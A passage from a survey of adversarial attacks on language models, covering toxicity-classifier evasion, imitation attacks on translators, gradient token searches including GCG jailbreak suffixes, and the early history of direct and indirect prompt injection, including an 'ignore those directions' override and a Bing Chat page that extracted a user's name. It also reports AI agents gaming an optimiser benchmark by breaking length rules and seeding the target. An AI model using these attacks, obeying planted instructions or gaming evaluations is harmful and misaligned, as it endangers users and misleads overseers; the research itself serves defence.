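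Five of these classifiers used whole words as input. Removing the spaces turns a comment into one long string outside their vocabulary, which they process as a single unknown word that carries almost no information. Adding "love" then gives them one known word, which is more common in harmless text. Their F1 scores, between 0.36 and 0.79 before the attack, fell to 0.01 or less. The other two classifiers used short sequences of characters, most of which remain when the spaces are removed. Their F1 scores fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55.

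The team also tested a direct equivalent of the good word attack, adding 10 to 50 common English words to the end of each hateful text. This reduced the F1 of the two character-based classifiers from 0.75 to 0.48 and 0.50. The attack works because the classifiers count harmless words as evidence that a text is harmless, even though adding friendly words to an insult does not make it friendly.

Training on altered examples restored most of the performance that classifiers lost when attackers added words. It did not help word-based classifiers when attackers removed the spaces, because each comment became a different unknown string. For character-based classifiers, a developer could remove all spaces before training and use, which reduced F1 by at most 0.03.

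### A target that changes without notice

Perspective scored the old misspellings better in 2018, which implied that Jigsaw had updated it, but users could not tell which version had produced a score. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and criticise Jigsaw for retraining the model without version numbers or a full record of changes. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a widely used set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49 per cent.

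A published attack success rate therefore describes a service only on the day of the test. A lower rate a year later could be due to a deliberate defence or to retraining for some other purpose, and outsiders cannot tell which. Attackers have the same difficulty, but they can test again. They may also find weaknesses that the documentation does not mention. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so an abusive passage after a long harmless opening could have gone unscored.

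Jigsaw eventually replaced the model with one that has no fixed vocabulary and reads text as bytes, the small units in which computers store characters. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) cite misspellings, deliberate disguises and the need to cover many languages as reasons for the change. They report better results on disguised text but describe the work against such attacks as ongoing.

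Reading bytes does not help Perspective detect insults that contain no offensive words. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, wrote 250 test sentences for the new model, most of them harassment, stereotypes or threats in polite language. Perspective scored a suggestive remark about a woman's dress at 22.9 per cent, while the team rated it at 85 per cent. Perspective also labelled all 18 harmless sentences with swear words as toxic. The team had chosen many of the sentences because Perspective got them wrong, so the results show the kinds of errors it makes but can't be used to estimate how often it makes them.

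Alexiou and Mertoguno tested negation again in *Not-in-Perspective* (2026). They inserted "not" before the most toxic words in 800 comments and counted Perspective as correct if it then scored the comment as non-toxic. It was correct 0.3 per cent of the time. This test is too harsh, because some comments contained other abuse that had not been negated, and adding "not" to an insult does not always make it harmless. It is also unclear which version of Perspective they tested. The paper appeared in February 2026, but its web references date from April 2022 or earlier.

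Their remedy leaves Perspective unchanged and adds a program that splits a comment into segments and has Perspective score each one. If a segment contains "not" and scores above 0.5, the program replaces its score s with 1 − s. It then averages the segments' scores, weighted by word count. For a comment ending in "you are not an idiot", this lowered the overall score from 0.80 to 0.11. The method was correct on 82 per cent of one set of comments and 87 per cent of the other. Someone who knew the rule might exploit it by adding "not" to real insults, but the paper does not test this.

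Perspective is still running in December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as its last day and says that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen as AI has improved. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, users looking for a replacement were advised to use general language models. An attacker could then try posting a comment that tells the model to approve everything, which an instruction-following model might obey but Perspective could only score.

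### Copying a translator in order to attack it

Perspective returned a score, but a translation service returns only a translation, without gradients or probabilities. An attacker therefore cannot run searches like those for universal triggers on the service itself. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) trained a copy of the service and ran the search on the copy. The idea of using a hidden classifier's answers to learn how to attack it goes back at least to spam research, in Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning*.

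In the first phase, the team sent about 4.5 million English sentences to the translators of Google, Bing and Systran and collected the German translations. They trained a copy of each service on these pairs, and estimated that the data for such a copy could cost as little as $10. On a standard set of news sentences, Google's translator had a BLEU score of 32.0 and its copy 31.5. The figures were 32.9 and 32.4 for Bing, and 27.8 and 27.6 for Systran. A copy of Google's Nepali–English translator, trained on about two million sentences, scored 22.0 compared with the original's 22.1.

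The attacker doesn't need to know how the original system works. In trials on the team's own models, the copies were good even when they used a different kind of network from the original and were trained on a different kind of text.

In the second phase, they searched for attacks on the copies, using the same gradient shortcut as the search for universal triggers, and sent the results to the real services. They tried four kinds of attack:

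- A targeted flip changes a few tokens so that one word of the translation becomes a chosen wrong word. In one example, a plea for help in heat of over 102°F came out of Google's translator as a plea about 22°C, a pleasant room temperature.
- Malicious nonsense starts with a threat or an insult and replaces as many tokens as possible without changing the translation. The English ends up as near-gibberish, but the German is still a threat.
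- A universal trigger is a phrase that ruins the translation of any text that comes before it.
- A suffix dropper is a phrase that makes the translator leave out both the phrase and everything after it.

The team tested the first two attacks on 200 sentences. For the flips, the target was a word with the opposite meaning, and the attack could not insert the English for that word or its synonyms. This restriction avoided the false successes that Wu and colleagues later found in Seq2Sick. "Transferred" in the table means the share of successful attacks on the copy that also worked on the real service.

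| Service | Flips that worked on the copy | Transferred | Nonsense that worked on the copy | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 88.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 90.5% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 91.0% | 11.0% |

Multiplying the two percentages gives the success rate against the real service. Flips worked on about 19 per cent of sentences for Google, 10 per cent for Bing and 18 per cent for Systran. These rates are far below those on the copies, but an attacker can prepare many versions and check which work. Copying the service also helped, because attacks built on an ordinary translation model, which had not learned from Google's output, transferred to Google only 8.8 per cent of the time.

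The team tested each universal attack on one service. The trigger for Systran was a single German word repeated seven times. Comparing Systran's translations with and without the trigger gave a BLEU score of 5.46, which means they had almost nothing in common. Adding seven random tokens instead gave scores of 62.2 and 58.8. The suffix dropper worked on Bing in 76 of 100 tests. A writer could use it to include a sentence in the English text that would be missing from the German translation.

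### A defence and its price

The team's defence makes a service harder to copy by returning translations that are still reasonable but less useful for training a copy. For each sentence, the service generates 100 alternative translations and discards those that differ too much from its normal one. It then estimates the gradient for each remaining translation, meaning how training on it would change a copy's parameters, and outputs the one whose gradient points furthest from the normal translation's.

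In a trial on the team's own German–English models, the defence lowered the copy's BLEU score from 34.5 to 32.7 and the service's from 34.6 to 33.8. At the strongest setting they tested, it cut the transfer rate of malicious nonsense from 38 to 27 per cent. Some attacks would still transfer even if nobody could copy the service, since 11.5 per cent transferred between two models trained on separate halves of the same data. An operator would have to accept slightly worse translations and generate 100 candidates for every sentence to stop less than a third of the attacks that would otherwise transfer.

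Wallace and colleagues reported the weaknesses to Google, Bing and Systran and sent them the proposed defence. Their paper states that the attacks worked as of April 2020, but not whether the companies replied or changed their systems.

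## How token search developed from classifiers to chat models

In 2020, Wallace and colleagues attacked their copies of translation systems with much the same search they had used to find universal triggers a year earlier. The search ranks possible replacement tokens by using gradients to estimate their effect on the loss, then computes the actual loss for the top-ranked ones. Other researchers soon adapted it to get better answers from language models and to audit them for faults. By 2023, a version of the search could make chat models comply with requests that their developers had trained them to refuse.

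### Triggers that improve a model's answers

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used trigger search in *AUTOPROMPT* to find out what BERT and RoBERTa had learned from general text before any task-specific training. These models predict missing words, so a user can turn a task into a blank to fill, for example by adding "this movie was" and a blank to a film review. The result depends heavily on the wording, and a poor prompt can make a model seem to have learned less than it has. The team, which included Wallace, therefore searched for the wording automatically.

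AutoPrompt puts a few trigger tokens and a blank after each input x. It calculates the probability of a label y by adding up the probabilities of several words that stand for it:

p(y | x, t) = Σ_{w ∈ V_y} p(blank = w | x, t)

Here t is the trigger and V_y is the set of words that a separate program chooses for label y. For positive reviews, the set included "marvelous" and, less obviously, "philanthrop". If the model gives these two words probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, they add 0.3 to the probability of the positive label.

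Like the 2019 search, this one improves one trigger position at a time, but it maximises the probability of each review's correct label instead of pushing every review towards the same label. To reduce overfitting, it computes the gradient on one batch of examples and tests the shortlisted tokens on another.

With the best trigger, RoBERTa labelled 91.4 per cent of film reviews correctly, compared with 85.2 per cent for a handwritten prompt and 96.7 per cent after retraining. For BERT, the figures were 82.3, 63.2 and 93.5 per cent. The team tested only one handwritten prompt, so trying more might have narrowed the gap. On factual questions, AutoPrompt's prompts produced the right answer 43.3 per cent of the time, compared with 34.1 per cent for the best earlier method that used a single prompt. Like the triggers used in attacks, the prompts were mostly nonsense. The best one for film reviews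 was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally".

### Moving between tokens in small steps

Another group of methods tries to avoid discrete search by letting the input take values between real tokens, where small gradient steps are possible. This is called continuous relaxation. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, gave every position in the text a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Their attack, GBDA, feeds the model the weighted average of the embeddings:

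e(π) = Σⱼ πⱼ eⱼ

If two tokens have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), a mixture of 70 per cent of the first and 30 per cent of the second is (0.7, 0.3). The attack adjusts the probabilities at all positions at once, using the Gumbel-Softmax method that Neekhara and colleagues had used for reprogramming. It then samples real tokens from the final probabilities and tests the resulting texts until the classifier mislabels one. The attacker can also send these texts to a different model that returns only labels.

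GBDA reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on AG's News from 95.1 to 2.5 per cent. It penalised changes in meaning, and its altered texts scored as similar to the originals on the Universal Sentence Encoder. TextFooler's word swaps had also scored as similar on that encoder, though they did not reliably preserve meaning.

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, introduced a method called PEZ, which keeps a list of embeddings ξ that need not match any real tokens. Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, describe its update, which in symbols is

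ξ ← ξ − α∇L(Proj(ξ))

where Proj replaces each embedding with that of the nearest real token and α sets the size of the step. PEZ therefore measures the gradient at real text but applies the step to the unrounded embeddings.

Suppose two tokens have embeddings 0 and 1, and the gradient at 0 gives a step of 0.2 towards 1. A search that rounded its position after every step would return to 0 each time. PEZ keeps the unrounded position, so it moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the nearest token is 1. PEZ can be used to find a text prompt that makes an image generator produce something similar to a given picture.

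### Searching for the prompt and the output together

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, wanted to find faults without having to specify the exact wrong output. An auditor might want to know whether any harmless prompt about a celebrity leads to abuse, whatever the abuse says. Their algorithm, ARCA, changes tokens in both the prompt x and the output o to maximise

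φ(x, o) + λ ln p(o | x)

The first term scores how well the pair matches the behaviour the auditor seeks, such as a French prompt with an English continuation. The second favours pairs where the model is likely to produce o after x, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Changing an output token affects both its own probability given the earlier text and the probability of the tokens after it. The gradient that earlier searches used captures only the effect on later tokens, so it is zero for the last output token. ARCA gets the token's own probability directly from the model, since one forward pass gives the probability of every possible next token. To estimate the effect on later tokens, it averages the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens instead of using only the gradient at the current one.

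The team tested the averaging separately by fixing the output in advance. They searched for prompts that would make GPT-2 produce toxic comments of three tokens, and excluded comments that no method produced. ARCA succeeded 58 per cent of the time, AutoPrompt 29 per cent and GBDA 4 per cent. When the search also had to choose the output, pairing non-toxic prompts with toxic continuations, AutoPrompt never succeeded, while ARCA reliably found examples. The team had to score toxicity one token at a time because the search fooled more sophisticated classifiers.

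### Robust models or weak searches?

These searches did poorly against the first chat models with safety training. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tried to make three models produce toxic phrases of one to three tokens in the middle of harmless conversations. The attacker could add 30 tokens to the user's message but could not alter the marker after it that opens the model's turn. ARCA succeeded 84 per cent of the time on GPT-2 and 61 per cent on LLaMA, which had no safety training. On Vicuna, a version of LLaMA with safety training, it succeeded 8 per cent of the time. GBDA succeeded 16, 10 and 1 per cent of the time on the same three models, in that order.

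Either Vicuna was robust or the searches were too weak to find the inputs that would defeat it. ARCA had succeeded only 2 per cent of the time on LLaMA when the added tokens came before the user's question instead of after it. Safety training could not explain that low rate, so the result already suggested that the searches were weak.

To separate the two explanations, Carlini and colleagues built test cases they knew were solvable. They put a huge number of short token sequences in front of Wikipedia passages and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 nearly always produces "Obama", but an open bracket earlier in the text can make it produce a closing bracket. The team selected outputs that occurred about once in a million tries, then tested whether each method could find an input that produced them. ARCA solved 11.1 per cent of the cases and GBDA 3.1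 per cent. With ten times as many tokens, ARCA still solved only 30.6 per cent and GBDA 9.5 per cent.

The failure of these searches was therefore poor evidence that a model was robust. But it was not evidence that Vicuna was vulnerable, so Carlini and colleagues turned to chat models that also accept pictures. By adjusting a picture's pixels, they made all four models they tested produce the chosen abuse every time. Such models convert a picture into embeddings before the language model processes it, so the result showed that some embeddings could defeat the safety training. Real tokens offer far fewer embeddings to choose from, an obstacle that He and Glass had also met, so the team only conjectured that a better text search would succeed.

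### GCG

A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published such a search. The team included Carlini and Nasr. Their attack adds a suffix of 20 tokens to a harmful request and minimises

L = −ln p(target | request, suffix)

The target is the start of a compliant reply, "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. A model that begins this way usually goes on to answer the request. The target includes the restatement because a suffix such as "Nevermind, tell me a joke" would also make "Sure" likely, but the model would then tell a joke instead of answering the original request.

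The search is called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at all 20 positions of the suffix.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens that should lower the loss most, which gives 5,120 possible replacements.
3. Pick 512 of these replacements at random and measure the true loss of each.
4. Make the one replacement with the lowest loss, even if it is slightly worse than the current suffix.

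AutoPrompt instead chooses a position first and tests replacements only there. If no token at that position helps much, the step is largely wasted, even if other positions have good replacements. In the comparison below, both methods tested 512 replacements per step for 500 steps and had the same targets.

| | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Original purpose | Finding prompts that bring out a model's knowledge | Making chat models comply with harmful requests |
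| Positions considered in each step | One | All |
| Replacements tested by true loss | From that position's shortlist | A random sample from all the shortlists |
| Exact harmful sentences, Vicuna | 25% | 88% |
| Exact harmful sentences, Llama 2 | 3% | 57% |
| New harmful requests, Vicuna | 98% | 98% |
| New harmful requests, Llama 2 | 35% | 84% |

The exact sentences averaged 16 tokens, and GBDA and PEZ got neither model to produce any of them. For the last two rows, the team built one suffix using 25 requests and tested it on 100 others. They summed the gradients across requests and added each new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones.

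These results showed that a search could find text that defeated the safety training of Vicuna and Llama 2. The new search method was not always necessary, since AutoPrompt did as well as GCG on new requests to Vicuna once it had the same target. Much of the success on Vicuna therefore probably came from asking only for the start of a compliant reply. The comparison may also have put AutoPrompt at a disadvantage, because it drew 512 replacements from a shortlist of 256 tokens at one position, so some of its tests would have been repeats.

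The suffixes also transferred to commercial models that the team could not inspect. An attack counted as successful if any of several suffixes worked, and the success rates on the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 were 86.6, 46.9 and 2.1 per cent respectively. Searching for longer could reduce transfer, because the suffix overfitted to the models used to build it.

### How much the gradient contributes

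Many variants of GCG followed. Their developers usually claimed to improve on it, but tested them on different models with different targets. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 search methods, which it calls optimisers, under the same conditions on four open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each optimiser ran 45 times per model, from three random starting points for each of 15 harmful requests. Every run had the same limit on computation, roughly what an original GCG run needs, although a few methods finished early by design.

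They ranked the optimisers in each run by the lowest loss each reached, then averaged the ranks. Two optimisers differ significantly if their average ranks are more than 1.48 apart.

| Optimiser | How it chooses replacements | Approximate mean rank of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | Like GCG, with changes to how it samples candidates | 3 |
| MAC | Like GCG, but also uses gradients from earlier steps | 3.5 |
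| GCG | Gradient shortlist, then true loss | 4.5 |
| RAL | Like PAL, but with random numbers in place of the gradient | 5 |
| HotFlip | Best gradient estimate, without checking the true loss | Last |

PAL was the only optimiser significantly better than GCG. The continuous relaxations, GBDA and PEZ, did worse than most. The ranking of optimisers by loss closely matched their ranking by how harmful the models' replies were.

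HotFlip, which relies on the gradient's estimate without checking it against the true loss, did significantly worse than every other method. RAL measures the true loss of every candidate without using the gradient, and its rank did not differ significantly from GCG's. Measuring the true loss therefore seems to matter more than choosing good candidates to measure. This fits Cardoso and colleagues' finding that many useful tokens had poor gradient scores on Gemma 2 2B.

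The gradient may still be useful. RAL tests 32 replacements per step and GCG tests 512, so RAL can take about 16 times as many steps with the same computation, which may explain some of its success. PAL is a closer comparison. It ranked about two places higher than RAL, a significant difference, but it also tests more replacements per step (128). Computing the gradient takes about as much computation as testing three replacements, so an attacker who has access to it loses almost nothing by using it. Ranks also do not show how large the differences in loss were.

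RAL's result is more important for an attacker without white-box access, because RAL needs only the probability that the model assigns to the target reply, not the model's parameters. But a service that returns only text does not reveal this probability either.

The gradient appears to matter more when the target is unnatural. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) tested how well different methods could make five models produce random sequences of ten tokens, again with equal computation for every method. GCG's average loss was 4.4, while four gradient-free methods had average losses between 10.5 and 15.7. RAL was not among them, so the comparison is indirect. One possible explanation is that a chat model is already fairly close to saying "Sure, here is", so many random replacements help a little, but very few bring it closer to a string of unrelated tokens.

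In the same test, later search methods did not always do better. The 2019 trigger search had an average loss of 8.2, AutoPrompt 9.2 and ARCA 7.1. AutoPrompt did worse than the method it was based on, but it was not designed to force random tokens.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also found that changes outside the search could have a large effect. On Gemma 3 12B, they replaced the usual "Sure"-style target with the opening of a reply from a version of the model that could no longer refuse. The median score of the resulting suffixes on new requests was more than one and a half times as high. A handwritten jailbreak template with tokens added by the search scored higher still, but most of its success came from the template rather than the added tokens.

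### Optimisers written by AI agents

Panfilov and colleagues ran their test of random sequences mainly to see whether AI agents could invent better search methods. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of 33 existing methods and asked it to write a better one. The agent repeatedly wrote an optimiser, ran it with a fixed amount of computation and read the results, producing about 100 versions. Because the targets were random, the agent could not exploit the meaning of a particular sentence.

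The best versions had an average loss of 1.85 on new targets, compared with 3.23 for the best existing method, or 2.51 after automatic tuning of its settings. On Llama 2 7B, however, the agent's two best optimisers did slightly worse than ordinary GCG. In a separate run, agents developed attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content. Their best optimiser got 80 per cent of new harmful requests past it, compared with 48 per cent for the best existing method.

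The agents mostly recombined published ideas and adjusted settings. The most successful optimiser for random targets combined two versions of a continuous relaxation from 2024 with another method's way of rescaling gradients. Continuous relaxation could therefore compete with GCG, even though GBDA and PEZ had failed badly in 2023. The few new ideas were mainly ways to free a stuck search, such as changing some tokens at random after a long period without progress. Claude's best loss on the training targets was 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access, and 0.12 when it started with the full library.

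Some of the apparent progress came from exploiting the test. After running out of real improvements against the OpenAI model, Claude made the suffix longer than the rules allowed and searched for random starting points that happened to work well. These changes lowered the loss on the training example but did not help with new examples.

GPT-5.5, another agent in the study, found a shortcut within eight attempts. The suffix could hold 15 tokens and the target had ten, so the agent started the search from an input that already contained the target. Its loss on new targets was 0.04, lower than any other optimiser's in that comparison. Panfilov and colleagues excluded the result because they wanted better search algorithms. They note that an input can also solve the task by telling the model to repeat the target, which requires no search.

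## The first prompt injections and how they differed from earlier attacks

The first prompt injections told a model to do something, such as repeat a phrase, so writing them required no search over tokens. Several people described them between May and November 2022, all using OpenAI's GPT-3.

### Who found the attack, and when

Jon Cefalu of Preamble found that he could override GPT-3's instructions in classification tasks, and the company e-mailed OpenAI about it on 3 May 2022. By Preamble's account, OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, and Preamble sent more examples the next day. Preamble's timeline also lists a message of 19 May about ways to reduce the risk. Willison credits a tweet of 13 May with the first use of the name "prompt injection". The tweet was a question about whether anyone could do the equivalent of SQL injection to services built on GPT-3, and so get the model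 to repeat its original instruction, and it included no demonstration.

In a comment on Schneier on Security's *prompt injection extraction attacks against ai systems* (2022), Cefalu wrote that he was the first to discover the problem. The evidence for when he discovered it is e-mails that Preamble itself published, and they do not rule out that someone else found the attack earlier and kept quiet. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022), an article for the security firm NCC Group, Selvi accepted that Cefalu had reported it first and wrote that it stayed confidential until Riley Goodside made it public in September.

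In *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*, Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2022) showed prompt injection working on GPT-3 and mentioned a report to OpenAI. They submitted the paper on 5 September, about a week before Goodside's tweet and 17 days before Preamble released its report. Seven of the eight authors worked at Preamble.

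Goodside's examples appeared on 11 or 12 September, depending on the time zone. In the first, the application's prompt asked GPT-3 to translate a text from English to French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore those directions and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt. Goodside then warned in the prompt that the text might contain directions designed to trick the model, and told the model not to follow them. GPT-3 still followed them.

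### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named the attack the next day and hoped it could be fixed the way SQL injection is, by sending the command and the data separately. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already had separate fields for the instruction and the input, and that commands in the input field still worked.

Goodside suggested putting the user's text in quotation marks to mark where it began and ended. Brian Mastenbrook got round this by closing the quotation early, adding a finished translation, and then giving directions for a "next" one. An SQL injection often begins the same way, with a quotation mark that ends the user name. But a programmer can reliably prevent that attack because a database follows fixed rules about where a quotation ends, whereas a language model only predicts what comes next.

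Four days after his first post, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but not prompt injection. In April 2023 he added a note to the first post saying that separating instructions from data was extremely difficult, if not impossible, in current language models. The comparison with SQL injection therefore explained the flaw well but suggested a remedy that did not exist.

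The idea came from web security, not from research on adversarial examples. Willison's post recommends the paper on universal triggers and the one by Branch and colleagues, but he credits other people with pointing him to both. One of them was a Hacker News user, upwardbound, who worked at Preamble. Willison edited the post after publishing it, so it is unclear when he learned of either paper.

### "Handcrafted adversarial examples"

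Branch and colleagues placed the attack within the older research by citing Alzantot and colleagues' work on word swaps and a 2019 paper on questions that people wrote to fool question-answering systems. They did not cite HotFlip, Jia and Liang's added sentences, universal triggers or adversarial reprogramming.

They defined an adversarial example in the usual way, as a small change to the input. Each of their 40 attacks told a model to ignore its previous instructions and classify an item as something unrelated. They then measured how far the model's output had changed, using BLEU, BERTScore and several distances, such as the number of character edits needed to turn one text into the other. Their main conclusion was that these measures often missed changes in meaning.

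For GPT-3, they gave no success rate and showed only one example, in which the attacker's label was nearly 14 percentage points more probable than the correct one. They reported that the injection worked 42.5 per cent of the time on BERT and 67.5 per cent on both RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. These three models fill in blanks and had no training in following instructions, so the results for them may only show that mentioning a word in the text makes a model more likely to put it in the blank.

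Branch and colleagues described all their models, including GPT-3, as not fine-tuned, so their account did not involve training on written instructions. Later that month, however, Preamble publicly described the problem as a weakness of instruction-following models.

### Goal hijacking and prompt leaking

Perez and Ribeiro published the first systematic measurements of prompt injection on GPT-3 in *Ignore Previous Prompt* (November 2022). They took 35 prompts for applications such as grammar correction from OpenAI's examples page and wrote a program that assembled attacks from interchangeable parts. They distinguished two goals. In goal hijacking, the attacker makes the application print a chosen phrase instead of doing its job. In prompt leaking, the attacker makes it print its own instructions, which its developer may want to keep secret. The table shows the results for goal hijacking.

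| What they varied | Version | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the command | Three variants | 35.7–43.6% |
| Delimiter in the attack text | None | 43.6% |
| | 4 characters | 52.2% |
| | 10 characters | 58.6% |
| | 20 characters | 56.4% |
| Phrase to print | Violent threat | 49.3% |
| | Statement of hatred | 58.6% |
| | Harmless phrase | 70.0% |
| Model | text-ada-001 | 13.8% |
| | text-babbage-001 | 29.5% |
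| | text-curie-001 | 23.8% |
| | text-davinci-001 | 30.5% |
| | text-davinci-002 | 58.6% |

A delimiter here is a string of characters that separates the attacker's command from the text before it. Adding ten characters raised the attack's success rate by 15 percentage points, but adding 20 worked no better. Developers use delimiters as a defence, to mark off untrusted text. A course by DeepLearning.AI and OpenAI recommended this, and Willison called the course's coverage of prompt injection very misleading.

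Vulnerability depended most on the model. The newest, text-davinci-002, was nearly twice as vulnerable as the next most vulnerable model, text-davinci-001. Among the others, vulnerability did not rise steadily with size, since the smaller Babbage was more vulnerable than Curie, though results for these two varied enough between runs that this could be chance. Harmless phrases were the easiest to inject, so a model's tendency to avoid printing abuse offers little protection against an attacker who wants innocent-looking text.

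Prompt leaking was harder. A plain command to print the instructions succeeded 2.9 per cent of the time, but asking the model to spell-check them raised this to 23.6 per cent. Attackers can also try again. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) recommends measuring an attack by its probability of success, p, and the roughly 1/p attempts it needs. At 23.6 per cent, an attack needs about four attempts, and the chance that at least one of the four succeeds is 1 − 0.764⁴, or 66 per cent. This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, but Perez and Ribeiro's figure is an average over 35 applications, some of which may have resisted every time.

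The public had already tried both kinds of attack on a live service. On 15 September 2022, a recruitment startup released a GPT-3 bot that replied to tweets about remote work. The AI Incident Database's *GPT-3-Based Twitter Bot Hijacked Using Prompt Injection Attacks* records that users made it generate any phrase they liked. One user got it to threaten the US president, and another got it to reveal its instruction to be positive about remote work.

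### Commands in other people's documents

Users typed their commands directly to the Twitter bot, and the main victim was the company that ran it. In February 2023, when chatbots were beginning to read web pages and e-mails, Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that a model processing text retrieved from outsiders is doing something close to running an outsider's program.

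In one demonstration, researchers hid an instruction in a web page and opened the page in Microsoft's browser, where the Bing Chat assistant could read it. The instruction told the assistant to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher playing the user asked about the weather. The assistant answered, then asked about plans and work, learned that the user was a journalist, and asked whether they wrote under their real name. Once it had a name, it urged the user to follow a link that would have sent the name to the attacker. The instruction specified only the goal, and the assistant came up with the conversation and the pretext for the link.

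The researchers tested Bing Chat with a web page stored on their own computer, and they reported examples rather than success rates. Bing Chat obeyed some commands from the page that it blocked when a user typed them, so filtering users' messages gave no protection against commands delivered this way. The researchers' attacks on GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, worked much less well inside larger programs.

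Greshake and colleagues cited Perez and Ribeiro for direct prompt injection. As precedents for their own attack, they named work on hijacking a model's functionality and on backdoors, where an attacker tampers with a model to make it react to a secret signal. They noted that prompt injection requires less skill and money than these attacks, and almost no knowledge of the model.

### The attacks compared

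The difference in skill is just as large for the attacks in earlier sections. The table compares the typical case of each attack.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Access and skill needed | Is the text readable? | Control gained | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small edits | Characters or words in one text | Gradients or many queries, and usually a search program | Yes, sometimes identical on screen | Usually a wrong label | People who rely on the classifier |
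| Added distractors | A sentence in a document | Knowledge of the question; the model's answers help | Yes, unless a search chose the words | A wrong answer, often the one planted | The person asking |
| Universal triggers | A phrase added to many inputs | White-box access to a model to find one, none to reuse it | Usually gibberish | A chosen label or answer, or a kind of text | The operator, or people who rely on the output |
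| Reprogramming | The whole input, and how to interpret the output | White-box access or many queries, plus solved examples | No | A new task on the attacker's own data | The owner, who pays for the computation |
| Direct prompt injection | The user's part of the prompt | Ability to type a request | Yes | A chosen output or task | Mainly the operator |
| Indirect prompt injection | Text in a page or e-mail | Ability to place text where the model will read it | Yes, but often hidden from the user | A chosen output or task, including actions the application can take | The user and anyone whose data the application can reach |

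### Exploiting an error or using an ability

Most of the earlier attacks exploited errors in the function a model had learned. A toxicity classifier should give a misspelled insult a high score, and BiDAF should have answered "John Elway" whatever the added sentence said about Jeff Dean. In each case a correct answer existed and attackers worked to keep it the same, so a model that made no errors would have resisted the attack. Reprogramming fits this description less well, because nobody had defined a correct label for a digit in a frame of noise.

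Prompt injection exploits the ability to follow requests, which developers train models to have. The attacker openly changes the meaning of the input by adding a request, and the model interprets it correctly and carries it out. Because the operator's instruction and the outsider's text reach the model as one sequence, the model can become better at following requests without becoming better at ignoring those from outsiders, as Zephyr-7B's poor result with planted questions suggested.

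*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* attributes prompt injection to the way the transformer architecture processes this sequence. The architecture cannot be the whole explanation, because BERT is also a transformer, and a BERT sentiment classifier can only output a label, whatever instructions its input contains. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) adds the missing part by attributing the attack to language models' ability to learn tasks from their input and to the training that makes them follow instructions.

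In 2022, Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen tested this explanation by running Perez and Ribeiro's attacks on other models (*Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense*, 2025). Goal hijacking succeeded 7.9 per cent of the time on GPT-2 and 8.6 per cent on Google's T5, compared with 18 to 31 per cent on four versions of GPT-3. GPT-2 tended to write something related to the command without carrying it out.

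Sandoval and colleagues recorded their highest attack success rate, 45.7 per cent, on OPT, a plain language model from Meta. Their test counted an attack as successful when the output was similar enough to the attacker's phrase, so an attack could succeed if the model repeated the phrase without following any instruction. They also concluded that larger models were more vulnerable, and put the success rate for the largest GPT-3 model at about four times that for the smallest. Their results for goal hijacking do not support this, with rates of 24.3 per cent for the largest and 26 per cent for the smallest.

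Prompt injection can also involve an error by the model. Goodside's prompt warned GPT-3 not to listen to directions in the text, which made clear which directions it should follow, but GPT-3 still followed the wrong ones. Better training could make such failures to follow instructions less common.

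## Which methods and lessons carried over to prompt injection

The first prompt injections needed no search, but many failed. From 2024, researchers used the older search methods to find text that makes injections more reliable. They also tested how far the older findings about transfer and defence still held.

### One trigger for any instruction

Wallace and colleagues (2019) put trigger words around a false answer to make BiDAF, a question-answering model, give that answer. The same trigger words still worked when they swapped in another answer of the same kind. In *Neural Exec*, Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024) extended this separation of the trigger from its payload, the text inside it, to whole instructions. They searched for a trigger that makes a model carry out any instruction placed inside the trigger.

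Their standard trigger has 15 tokens before the payload and 5 after it. The search looks for the trigger t that maximises

E[ln p(F(a) | S(t, a))]

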